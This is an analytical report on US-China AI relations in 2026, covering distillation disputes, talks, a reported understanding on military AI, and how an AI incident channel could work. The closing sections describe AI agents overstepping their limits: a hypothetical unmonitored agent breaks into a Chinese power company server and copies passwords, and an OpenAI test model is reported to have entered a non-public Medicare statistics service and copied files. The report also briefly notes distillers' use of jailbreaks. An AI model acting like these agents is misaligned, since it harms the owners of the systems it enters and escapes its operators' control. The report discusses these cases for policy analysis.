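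The same month, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to an article on Just Security, an American site on law and national security. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which may be few enough for each account to pass as an ordinary customer's.

The White House took up the complaint on 23 April, three weeks before Trump arrived in Beijing. Michael Kratsios, director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memorandum accusing entities based mainly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns". Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) noted that this could complicate the visit. According to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued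 memorandum*, Kratsios said the campaigns used jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions) and networks of proxy accounts.

Kratsios conceded that distilled copies did not match the full abilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*. But he wrote that distillation let developers strip out security protections. If he is right, a distilled model could be more useful to a criminal than the original, even if it is weaker, so protecting American companies' models from distillation would also help prevent misuse by third parties.

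The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill that would require the government to publish a list of those responsible and would let the president sanction them. In the same week, the State Department reportedly sent Beijing a formal message, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The two presidents agreed to talk about AI only weeks after the US government accused Chinese companies of theft.

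#### The July talks in Chengdu

American and Chinese officials discussed distillation at meetings in Chengdu, China, in July, two months before the first of the new AI dialogues. US Commerce Department officials told Chinese regulators that collecting American models' output could in some cases amount to intellectual property theft. This account comes from unnamed people familiar with the discussions, cited in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation.

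The Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting where it involved theft, but made no concrete commitments. Distillation is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to train competitors. The two governments could, for example, agree that opening accounts under false names is fraud without agreeing that training on a model's answers is wrong.

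#### The advisory of 8 September

On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint advisory that named six Chinese companies. The table follows The Next Web's company-by-company account, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

| Company | American models it allegedly used | When |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok | Since late 2024 |
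| Moonshot | Claude and GPT | From mid-2025 |
| Alibaba | Claude and GPT-5 | Late 2025 |
| MiniMax | Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, among others | Not stated |
| StepFun | Not stated | Late 2025 and early 2026 |
| Z.ai | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus | By mid-2026 |

According to the agencies, the companies hid their requests by spreading them over many accounts, using cloud providers and resellers that removed identifying details, and switching automatically to another route when a provider blocked one. In some prompts, they asked a model to imagine and describe the reasoning behind an answer it had just given. Developers often hide this reasoning from customers because it is especially useful for training a rival model.

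On the Chinese government's role, the agencies wrote only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other records and found that government documents encourage distillation but do not tell companies to distil American models. The evidence that the government tolerated the campaigns is stronger than the evidence that it directed them.

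The agencies also suggested that American companies subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, without telling them. The Next Web objected that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and have no way of knowing. The proposal could also make it harder for Chinese businesses to trust American models.

#### China's reply

The next day, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and said distillation was a "neutral technical means" that American companies also used. The spokesperson added that some American companies had admitted to distilling Chinese models, and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. Scholars at Fudan University had interpreted the April memorandum as a sign of American unease over China's progress, especially in open-source models.

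The ministry was right that developers commonly use distillation. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reported that the American agencies acknowledged this. It also reported that American AI companies face lawsuits for allegedly training on copyrighted work. Hsiao (2026) reported in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers were building products on Chinese open models.

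But building on an open model usually requires no deception, because its developer has offered it for that purpose. The American complaint was largely about false accounts, disguised traffic and broken terms of service, and the ministry's statement addressed none of these. The ministry's charge of double standards is therefore stronger against a general attack on distillation than against the advisory's specific complaints.

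#### How much does distillation explain?

An American official told Reuters that Washington saw industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The September advisory calls distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. Even if true, that would not show how much of the models' improvement came from distillation.

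In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used the technique on a small scale in published research. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model and compiled 10,750 training examples in two languages, which they used to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the technique is attractive because an American model answers a hard question once and the Chinese team can reuse the answer many times.

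Distillation reduces the need for computing power, which American export controls have made scarce in China, but does not eliminate it. The student model still has to be large enough to learn from the examples, and training and running it still costs money. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

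The advisory also challenges the well-known figure of $5.6 million for training DeepSeek's model, because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. But buying a model's answers can be cheap. Developers pay by the token, a short piece of text. At $25 per million tokens, for example, a billion tokens would cost $25,000. The more important omission is what the American companies spent building the models that produced the answers.

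Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is some evidence that copying is not the whole explanation. By Anthropic's account, it matched Mythos Preview at writing complete exploits within about five months, although Z.ai had no ordinary access to that model and so could not easily copy it. Z.ai could still have learned much from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus, as the advisory alleges.

A better test would be to train the same model twice, once with the distilled examples and once without them. Only the Chinese companies could do this with their own models, and they have little reason to publish the results. Just Security's article on the April measures, which favours sanctions, acknowledged that the public record did not yet show how central distillation was to any particular laboratory. The advisory later added much detail about what the companies had taken. Distillation has clearly helped Chinese progress, but it has not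 been shown to be the main cause.

### Disagreement in Washington

The Trump administration agrees that the US should keep its lead in AI, but is divided over how. *Scoop* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported that Bessent had confronted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in the White House Situation Room over Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department was reluctant to designate the company as a possible security threat.

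Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer also wanted tighter rules, according to CNN's *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). The Commerce Department resisted the rule on remote access to chips for some time before issuing it on 16 November. Trump declined to take sides, saying of Bessent and Lutnick that one "wants to be friendly with China" and the other "wants to have a blow-up with China".

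Bessent was nonetheless leading the AI talks. He evidently saw no contradiction between discussing AI with China and denying it chips, which fits his argument in May that America could talk because it was ahead. The Commerce Department was not lenient about everything either, since its officials had raised distillation in Chengdu. Waldvogel, Cook and Lerman (2026) wrote in *Nvidia turmoil exposes growing rift inside Trump's White House* that Trump's reluctance to decide left a power struggle among his economic advisers unresolved. Chinese negotiators therefore could not be sure that one department's concession would survive another's objections.

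Many members of Congress wanted to go further than the president. The House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, and senators were seeking power to review licences for chip sales to China, as Tang reported. American companies were also divided. Nvidia had campaigned to sell chips to China and opposed a ban on Chinese open models, while OpenAI and Anthropic wanted protection from Chinese competitors that they accused of copying them. The sanctions bill worried some in the industry because cloud companies would have to screen their customers more carefully.

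### Disagreement in Beijing

Disagreements within the Chinese government are harder to see, because its officials rarely criticise each other in public. Lizzi Lee, writing in the DigiChina forum, distinguished "security hawks" from "development boosters". The hawks would accept American chips only temporarily, while China builds its own industry. The boosters want Chinese companies to have the computing power they need now. Lee proposed judging which camp was winning by how many H200 chips China let in, and by November the number was small.

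The same tension affects AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Lee wrote that Beijing wanted to regulate agents but also saw them as a chance to overtake the United States, so it was likely to tighten the rules while speeding up deployment.

Chinese commentators also disagreed about what to ask of the Americans. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told AFP that discussing chips in separate meetings might create a better atmosphere for the AI talks. Chen Xia, a columnist from Shandong province, listed access to technology and the easing of export controls among the issues China truly cared about. He expected Washington to concede nothing on them and the talks to produce a few "toothless" clauses on risk. If officials share Chen's priorities, they will see an agenda limited to safety as an American one.

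### Is Beijing becoming more worried about AI?

Official Chinese documents have described the danger of losing control of AI in increasingly strong terms since 2024, according to the Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). A safety framework of September 2024, which the Cyberspace Administration guided, said that future AI might obtain resources on its own, copy itself and seek power. The 2025 version added that this could follow a sudden leap in intelligence, and made preventing loss of control one of its principles. A newer version warned that AI might show a "self-accelerating trend", according to Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026).

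In May 2026 Chinese regulators issued guidelines for AI agents. Under these guidelines, developers must improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. Xi said in Shanghai in July that AI should always remain under human control.

In August Sun Xiaobo, a Chinese foreign ministry official, told a UN meeting that China was speeding up research on a broader AI law. On 3 November the National Development and Reform Commission said the country would accelerate AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as the Chinese news site ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (November 2026).

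The strongest warning came the same month in *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal. It argued that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026) on the forum LessWrong, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

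These statements may not change much. Thorbecke noted that Beijing dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering" and saw calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back. Some of Beijing's concern is about American power, not AI in general. In September, State Security Minister Chen Yixin named Mythos and an OpenAI cyber model as risks to China's critical infrastructure. Warning about global dangers also helps China argue for a larger role in making global rules. A planned law does not restrict anyone until the government passes and enforces it.

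The guidelines for agents are better evidence of real concern than the speeches, because they set expectations for Chinese developers. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, judged in December that China's AI industry was finding it harder to treat safety as a minor concern. The clearest proof of real concern would be a binding rule that made a leading Chinese company delay or withhold a valuable model because it was dangerous. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks in August, but as far as is publicly known, that was the company's own decision.

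### Which aims can the two governments reconcile?

Aims are shared if both governments want the same result, compatible if each can pursue its own aims without blocking the other's, and conflicting if one can succeed only at the other's expense.

| | American aim | Chinese aim |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | Keep powerful models from criminals and terrorists | Guard against misuse of AI |
| Shared | Stop models from escaping test environments | Keep AI under human control |
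| Compatible | Develop the most capable models | Spread AI through factories and other industries |
| Compatible | Agree on practices with China directly | Help poorer countries use AI and take part in the UN's work |
| Compatible | Stop the use of fraudulent accounts | Keep distillation as a legitimate technique |
| Conflicting | Stay well ahead of China | Catch up and have equal standing |
| Conflicting | Deny China the most advanced chips | End American technology restrictions |
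| Conflicting | Spread American practices and values | Make global rules in which all countries have an equal say |

The compatible aims stay compatible only if neither government takes them too far. For example, action against fraudulent accounts would lose Chinese support if it became a general ban on distillation. Rivalry also complicates the shared aims. To show that a model is under control, a developer may have to reveal how capable it is, and each government has reasons to keep that from the other.

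## What came of the agreement by December 2026?

By early December 2026, the two governments had held a first AI session, set up a standing dialogue and agreed to create a direct channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans must take part in major military decisions. Neither government had published the protocol of best practices that he promised in May.

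### From the July plans to the first session

In July the Washington Examiner relayed a Reuters report that Bessent would lead the American side in talks before Xi's visit to Washington on 24 September (*US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, 2026). The dates were not final, and neither the White House nor the Treasury would comment.

Paul Triolo told Reuters that a first meeting was unlikely to solve any major problem. He expected the two sides to try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model. Any rule on testing frontier models would need that definition. The United States also had few settled practices to offer. Its government was still discussing voluntary standards for new models with American companies, and members of Congress were considering whether to impose legally binding ones.

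The session took place in New York on Sunday 20 September, during the eighth round of trade consultations between the two countries. He Lifeng led the Chinese delegation and Bessent the American one, and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer also attended. A Xinhua report carried by China Daily mentions AI only in one sentence at the end, which says the teams "held dialogues on AI-related issues". The report names no specialists in AI testing or security, so it is unclear whether China got the technical talks it had reportedly wanted in July.

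Four days later He Yadong, a spokesman for China's Commerce Ministry, called the session the first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The reference to the trade mechanism distinguishes the session from the Geneva talks of 2024, which China had already counted as the first meeting of an intergovernmental AI dialogue. He Yadong said the trade negotiators had reached several points of consensus on subjects such as tariff cuts and the new trade and investment bodies, but on AI he reported only that a dialogue had taken place.

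Euronews' *US and China to seek 'AI dialogue' to communicate shared concerns* (2026) reported that one topic the officials discussed was creating a channel for communicating concerns about AI. Later that week, the presidents agreed to set up such a channel, so the New York session probably helped prepare it.

In May Bessent suggested that talks might begin within four to eight weeks, but the first session came after more than 18 weeks. The Board of Trade, which the two countries also agreed on in May, took even longer to meet. Its first meeting was on 13 November, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

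### What Trump and Xi said at the White House

Xi's state visit lasted from 23 to 25 September and was his first trip to Washington in more than a decade. By then AI was a much more prominent public issue than it had been in May. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned and accused it and other AI companies of gambling with people's lives. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX then called for stricter regulation of the most advanced AI, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that such regulation would require cooperation with China, but he also wanted to keep China from becoming the dominant AI power.

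Both governments were suspicious at first, and each evidently thought that slowing AI development would benefit the other. Trump called fears that AI might destroy humanity a "sick conspiracy" to help China win the race. China's leaders and state-backed media described Amodei's warnings as fearmongering to help the United States.

Shortly before he met Xi on 24 September, Trump wrote on social media that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) took this to mean he still opposed guardrails. He was reluctant to add them because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

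Xi said the two countries had "both the capability and responsibility" to manage AI for good and to keep its development "always under human control". In the talks he proposed that they continue their AI dialogue and work together to prevent misuse. Two days later Vice-President Han Zheng told the United Nations that countries should put people first when developing AI.

Xi sounded much more willing than Trump to accept limits, but he named none that China would adopt. During the visit, Trump agreed to a standing dialogue and an incident channel. He could accept both and still oppose guardrails, because neither required an American company to change a model or delay its release.

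### The two official texts

The White House published its account of the visit on 25 September as *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's State Council released its own text the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes the passages on AI from both.

| | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
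| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its establishment |
| Purpose | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one for SI incidents | Agreed to establish one for AI incidents |

The passages make the same three points in the same order, and much of the wording is identical, so the two governments must have settled the language together or one adapted the other's draft. In May they described the agreement separately and in very different terms, and the White House left AI out of its written list of results. The September texts are two documents, not a signed agreement, but for the first time since Trump returned to office, each government could hold the other to written commitments on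 AI.

The American and Chinese texts differ slightly on the date. A meeting in October would have fit the American text but not the Chinese one, while a meeting in mid-November would have fit both on an ordinary reading. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) repeated the American "by November", and Xinhua reported in English that the next round would be in November.

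Both texts announce a new dialogue but refer to the "next" exchange. The simplest explanation is that the two governments counted the New York session as the first exchange and then made the arrangement permanent.

Both governments said the purpose of the talks was to exchange views, as the Americans had said of the Geneva talks in 2024. Neither passage mentions a protocol, the testing of models or non-state actors. The channel was the commitment most likely to lead to practical work, but in September the governments had only agreed to establish it.

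### "Super intelligence" and "artificial intelligence"

Before 2026, "superintelligence" usually meant a future AI far more capable than any person. Trump uses "super intelligence" for all AI because he thinks the word "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. On 29 September, four days after Xi's visit ended, Trump signed an order requiring the US government to use the new term, as China's state broadcaster, CCTV, reported in *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026).

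The White House said Trump and Xi had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) and Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

China did not adopt the term. The State Council's text uses "AI" throughout the passage on the dialogue. The Chinese readout of the next summit, in November, uses "super intelligence" once, when summarising Trump's remarks, and "artificial intelligence" when reporting Xi's. Xi may not have objected when Trump explained his preference, and the White House may have treated that as agreement.

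The two governments used different names for the technology, which need not cause trouble as long as both mean all of it. But readers could easily take a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to concern only hypothetical future systems, although it also covers models that people already use. In July Triolo hoped the two sides might agree on what a frontier model is, but by December they had published no definition.

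### Between the summits

After Xi went home, Chinese state media presented the dialogue as a lasting institution. CCTV called the incident channel an important breakthrough because it turned an intention in principle into a regular arrangement. A China Economic Net commentary of 1 October, *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), described the dialogue as a new standing platform. It proposed a long list of subjects, including research for the public good, safety assessment, limits on how people may use AI, emergencies and global rules. The list is much broader than Bessent's agenda in May, but the two governments' promise to discuss "risks and benefits" could cover almost all of it.

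CCTV also quoted Kevin Rudd, the head of the Asia Society, as saying that the two sides had reached an understanding in principle on the channel as early as May and that, as far as he knew, it was already running. The May date fits the Wall Street Journal's report before the Beijing summit that the two governments were discussing an AI hotline. His claim that the channel was already running is harder to accept, because he was not speaking for either government and more than a month later Bessent still said only that the two sides had agreed to establish it.

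Bessent gave the fullest American description of the dialogue on 10 November, at the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. According to The Straits Times, he said the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, which was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two countries to share "best practices" for testing advanced models before release and keeping "human judgment firmly in command".

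The phrase "best practices" had also been central to his announcement in May. This time he made the plan more concrete by naming two things the practices would cover. He did not call the result a protocol, though, and the reported passages do not mention non-state actors. Almost six months after his first announcement, he was still describing something he expected to happen.

Bessent warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries. At the same dinner, Chinese ambassador Xie Feng called for cooperation on trade, technology and other subjects and for careful handling of disagreements, according to Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”事宜* (2026). Phoenix TV also reported that the American side would make superintelligence a focus of its consultations with China in Shenzhen.

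On 12 November, the China Daily editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) supported US–China talks on AI as a way to control risks. It also called Washington inconsistent for promoting cooperation on AI while restricting exports of advanced technology to China. Four days later, the US Commerce Department issued its rule on remote access to advanced chips.

### The Shenzhen summit

Trump and Xi met for the third time that year on 19 November in Shenzhen, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) leaders' meeting. Bessent had said he would travel with Trump, and He Lifeng attended for China, so the heads of both September trade delegations were probably in the city.

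The Chinese readout, Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), has one sentence on AI at the end of its account of Xi's remarks, after Taiwan, trade, drugs, illegal migration and telecoms fraud. Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more, guard against AI safety risks and always keep AI under human control. According to the readout, Trump proposed more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence.

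The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship of constructive strategic stability. The plan would put the presidents' understandings into practice, so it could include AI. The readout does not list the plan's contents or give a deadline for it.

Trump told NBC that he and Xi had discussed SI and agreed that it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance. He said they had not discussed what "minimum" meant. This was a change of tone from two months earlier, when he had wanted to leave AI exactly where it was. But the same day he spoke to NBC, he also said he would not allow strong regulations to control SI. Both statements can be true if the guardrails are very light. The Chinese readout does not mention guardrails.

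### The understanding on military decisions

Bessent announced a more specific result on 20 November, again on CNBC. He said Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be "involved in any military decisions" by SI, which should not be "autonomous for major military actions". He called this very important. He counted the agreement among the main achievements of the trip, according to Reuters, and said that competition between the two countries would not affect it. Later in the interview he restated the agreement as "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

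The first of these versions covers every military decision, while the others cover only major actions or the launch of a major operation. A ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles would break the first version but probably not the others. A swarm of drones that choose their own targets after takeoff would satisfy the last version if a commander ordered the launch, although this kind of weapon worries many critics of military AI.

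The word "involved" is also weak, because an officer who approves a machine's recommendation without checking it is involved in the decision. CNN reported in September that a US intelligence analyst had used a chatbot that wrongly identified a merchant ship's cargo as nuclear material, an incident that CCTV also described to Chinese viewers. American forces were preparing to board the ship when an officer looked more closely at the intelligence and discovered that AI had helped to write it. The analyst was involved from the start and the error still got through, until a second person checked the evidence and the operation was stopped.

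The understanding reached in Lima in 2024 applies only to the use of nuclear weapons, but it calls for human "control", and both governments described it in almost the same words in their readouts. The Shenzhen understanding would cover far more military activity, but it is more loosely worded and less well documented, which makes it harder for either government to hold the other to it. Still, it suggests that Trump's administration had accepted a principle close to the one Biden agreed on with Xi, something Sullivan could not promise when he left office.

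China did not confirm Bessent's account in its readout. Xi said at the White House in September that the development of AI should always be under human control, but he did not mention the armed forces in that sentence. He had said almost the same thing in July, when he told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI must always remain under human control. That passage was about laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, as reported in CCTV's *习近平：确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下* (2026). His September statement is therefore not evidence of a new military commitment to the United States.

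It does not contradict Bessent either, because a rule that AI must always stay under human control would, taken literally, include weapons. China's silence on 19 November does not prove that Xi had agreed to nothing, since China also left the original AI agreement out of its first readout of the May summit and confirmed it several days after the summit. But by early December, no Chinese statement repeating Bessent's terms was widely known. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

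Neither government would have to change much to comply with the loosest version of the understanding. Secretary Hegseth's strategy for the Pentagon, which CCTV quoted, calls for "AI-first" forces in every field of warfare. Such forces could use AI to gather intelligence, propose targets and steer weapons while a person still gives the order to begin an operation. The understanding would restrict both governments more if they agreed on which decisions a human must make, how much time and information that person needs, and what happens after the order.

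### Was the November exchange held?

There is no known public record of a separate session of the AI dialogue in November, and the Chinese readout from Shenzhen does not mention one. On 24 November, five days after the summit, the financial news outlet Caixin published an opinion article on what the dialogue should discuss next, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026). Abiri still described the next exchange as set for November, and his opening paragraphs do not say that it had happened. This is weak evidence about whether the session took place, since he may have written the article earlier or repeated the September announcement.

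The presidents' meeting may have counted as the exchange. In September, Yonhap had expected it to, because the date in the White House's text matched the APEC summit. Bessent's statement that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue also supports this reading, and officials could have discussed AI there without announcing it. If so, both governments kept to the timetable, but the public learned very little about what they had exchanged. By contrast, the Chinese Commerce Ministry had announced the New York session within four days.

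The two sides may also have postponed the session. The new chip rule of 16 November and the scandal over Nvidia's Jensen Huang would have given either side a reason, but no official is known to have said so.

Abiri's article also points to a gap in the agreement. He argued that an incident channel is useful only after something has gone wrong, so the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Bessent had named the same subject in his New York speech. An exchange of testing methods would therefore have been the natural topic for a November session, but there is no sign yet that one took place.

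Trump and Xi were expected to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the summit of the Group of 20 (G20) large economies, which the United States was due to host in Miami in December. The Straits Times' report gives no agenda for the meeting, and neither government is known to have announced plans to discuss AI there. The summit would be an obvious occasion for the two governments to publish something on the missing November exchange, the action plan or the military understanding, if they had anything ready.

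### The results compared with the promises of May

| Promised or described in May | Position in early December |
|---|---|
| Guo Jiakun: a dialogue between the two governments | A first session in September and a standing dialogue that both governments announced in writing |
| Bessent: a protocol of best practices | No published text; in November Bessent still expected an exchange of practices |
| Bessent: keeping powerful models from non-state actors | No published joint measure; Xi proposed guarding against misuse |
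| Trump: "guardrails" | "Minimum guardrails", which Trump did not define |

Events matched China's account of the agreement more closely than Bessent's, mainly because China had promised less. The two governments held talks, as Guo had said they would. Bessent had described a document with a specific purpose, but nothing published by December fits that description.

The talks produced two things that neither government had announced in May: the plan for an incident channel and the reported understanding on military decisions. Both concern what the two states might do to each other, by accident or in a crisis, whereas Bessent's protocol was about criminals and terrorists. The emphasis had moved from a danger that rivals could easily discuss to harder ones. Public alarm over AI that autumn may have contributed to this shift, though no official has given it as the reason.

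In a CNBC interview on 20 November, Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using in cyberattacks. In May he had wanted a joint protocol to address the same danger by keeping powerful models out of the wrong hands. Z.ai had scheduled the release of GLM-5.3's weights for the end of August, about three weeks before the two governments held their first session.

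## How would a US–China channel for AI incidents work?

By early December 2026 the two governments had agreed to set up a direct channel for AI incidents, but neither had published how it would work. The line between the two capitals is probably the easiest part to build. Before anyone can use it, someone at an AI company has to notice and report an incident, and officials have to decide to tell a rival government. In the closest real case, which involved an American company and the Australian government, almost twelve weeks passed before the company sent its first warning.

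### What the two governments have made public

Bessent proposed the channel to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September. ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) described it as a system for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. The discussion did not cover chip export controls, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal, as Stanciuc reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Within a week, each government had announced the channel in one sentence. On 10 November, Bessent told an audience in New York that it would carry rapid warnings of serious incidents, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Two days later, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) described it as still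 in development.

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that the public statements do not specify who would staff the channel, which incidents qualify or what the receiver should do after an alert. Bessent wanted swift notice but gave no deadline.

His descriptions also differ in scope. In September he proposed alerts about threats to national security, which could include a criminal gang's attack with any model. In November he spoke of each government reporting serious incidents involving its own country's models. Open-weight models make the November version harder to apply. If a gang in a third country attacks a bank with a downloaded copy of GLM-5.3, the model is Chinese, but Z.ai and Beijing may both be unaware of the attack.

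The White House has set one political limit. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). The administration will probably accept a duty to send messages more readily than a duty to act on them.

### From a laboratory to the other capital

A warning has to pass through seven steps, and it can fail at any of them.

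| Step | What has to happen | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The company notices what its model has done | Nobody is watching, and the evidence sits in old logs |
| Report | The company tells its own government | It fears penalties, lawsuits or lost customers |
| Decision | Officials decide whether to tell the other country | They fear revealing a weakness, or departments disagree |
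| Message | The sender sets out the facts | The two sides use terms differently, or the first facts are wrong |
| Authentication | The receiver confirms who sent the message | A forger imitates an official, or an intruder controls the line |
| Reply | The receiver confirms receipt and asks questions | Nobody on duty may answer, or leaders order silence |
| Follow-up | Both sides correct the facts and review the case | One side publishes the message to embarrass the other |

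A company has good reasons to keep quiet about an intrusion. To report it, the company must admit that its software entered somebody else's computer without permission, which may be a crime. It must also make that admission to the government that regulates it, which could delay its next model. In American aviation, pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty. A similar rule that excluded deliberate break-ins would give AI companies less reason to keep quiet.

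In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, Karson and Koh write that neither country has a well-developed domestic system for companies to report AI incidents. They want the governments to start setting up the channel anyway, because that will take time and the risks are growing quickly. That is reasonable, but until companies report reliably, neither government can assume from the other's silence that no incident has occurred.

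Officials who receive a report must then decide whether to warn the other country. A warning may reveal that a leading laboratory lost control of a model, show what an unreleased model can do, or expose a software flaw that the sender's own spies were using. Officials will weigh these risks against the chance that the other country discovers the intrusion and misunderstands it. Silence looks safer if the model hid its tracks well, but a well-hidden intrusion is also the most alarming kind to discover later.

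The receiver has to know that a message is real. AI can now imitate an official's voice and writing, and an incident may have compromised email, so an ordinary phone call or email is not good enough. The two sides would need a dedicated encrypted line, codes exchanged in advance and a second route for confirming urgent messages, and they would have to test all of these regularly.

### A hypothetical case

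Suppose an American company is testing an unreleased AI agent and nobody there is monitoring it. The company has asked the agent to compare electricity use in several Chinese provinces, expecting it to use published figures. A provincial power company's statistics page blocks the agent's requests. The agent finds a flaw in the server behind the page and uses it to run commands there. It copies a settings file that contains passwords and writes a small file to check whether it has write access. It then finds the figures and stops.

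The next day, the power company's security staff find commands from rented American servers, stolen passwords that might open other systems and a file they cannot explain. A spy preparing to sabotage the grid might begin the same way. The staff cannot see the agent's instructions, which would show that it was only looking for statistics. If the AI company was running hundreds of copies of the agent, several provinces might report break-ins within the same hour, which would look like a coordinated campaign.

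During a crisis over Taiwan, officials in Beijing might assume that the United States had attacked deliberately, and retaliate by breaking into American systems. Officials in Washington, who have never heard of the test, would see an unprovoked Chinese attack. The same could happen in the other direction, since Americans already suspect that Chinese hackers have hidden code in American infrastructure.

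To prevent this, a first message from Washington would have to contain:

- the addresses of the affected systems and the exact times, so that Chinese staff can find the activity in their own records;
- what the agent did, including every file it copied or wrote and any passwords it obtained;
- whether the agent has stopped, and whether other copies are still running;
- the task the company had given it, and a statement that no government agency had ordered the intrusion;
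- what the power company should do now, such as changing passwords and deleting the file;
- what the Americans do not yet know, when they will write again and whom to contact.

The message could leave out the model's design, its test scores and how the company monitors it. The flaw in the server is harder to handle, because American companies may run the same software. Washington could arrange for American users to repair their systems at the same time, or limit the first message to advice on taking the server offline.

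Beijing would still have to decide whether to believe the message, because a government caught spying could also blame a runaway agent. The detail about files and times helps, because Chinese staff can check it and a spy would be unlikely to point out a hidden file that the staff had missed. But they cannot check the statement that no agency was involved. If one government discovered that the other had used the channel to cover up an intelligence operation, it would have little reason to believe later warnings.

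### What happened in Australia

Something similar happened to Australia in June 2026, when OpenAI was testing an experimental model that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reports that one of the model's tasks was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The model had trouble finding the answer and discovered a way into non-public parts of a statistics service for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. There it ran commands, copied internal files and wrote new ones. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached anyone's medical records.

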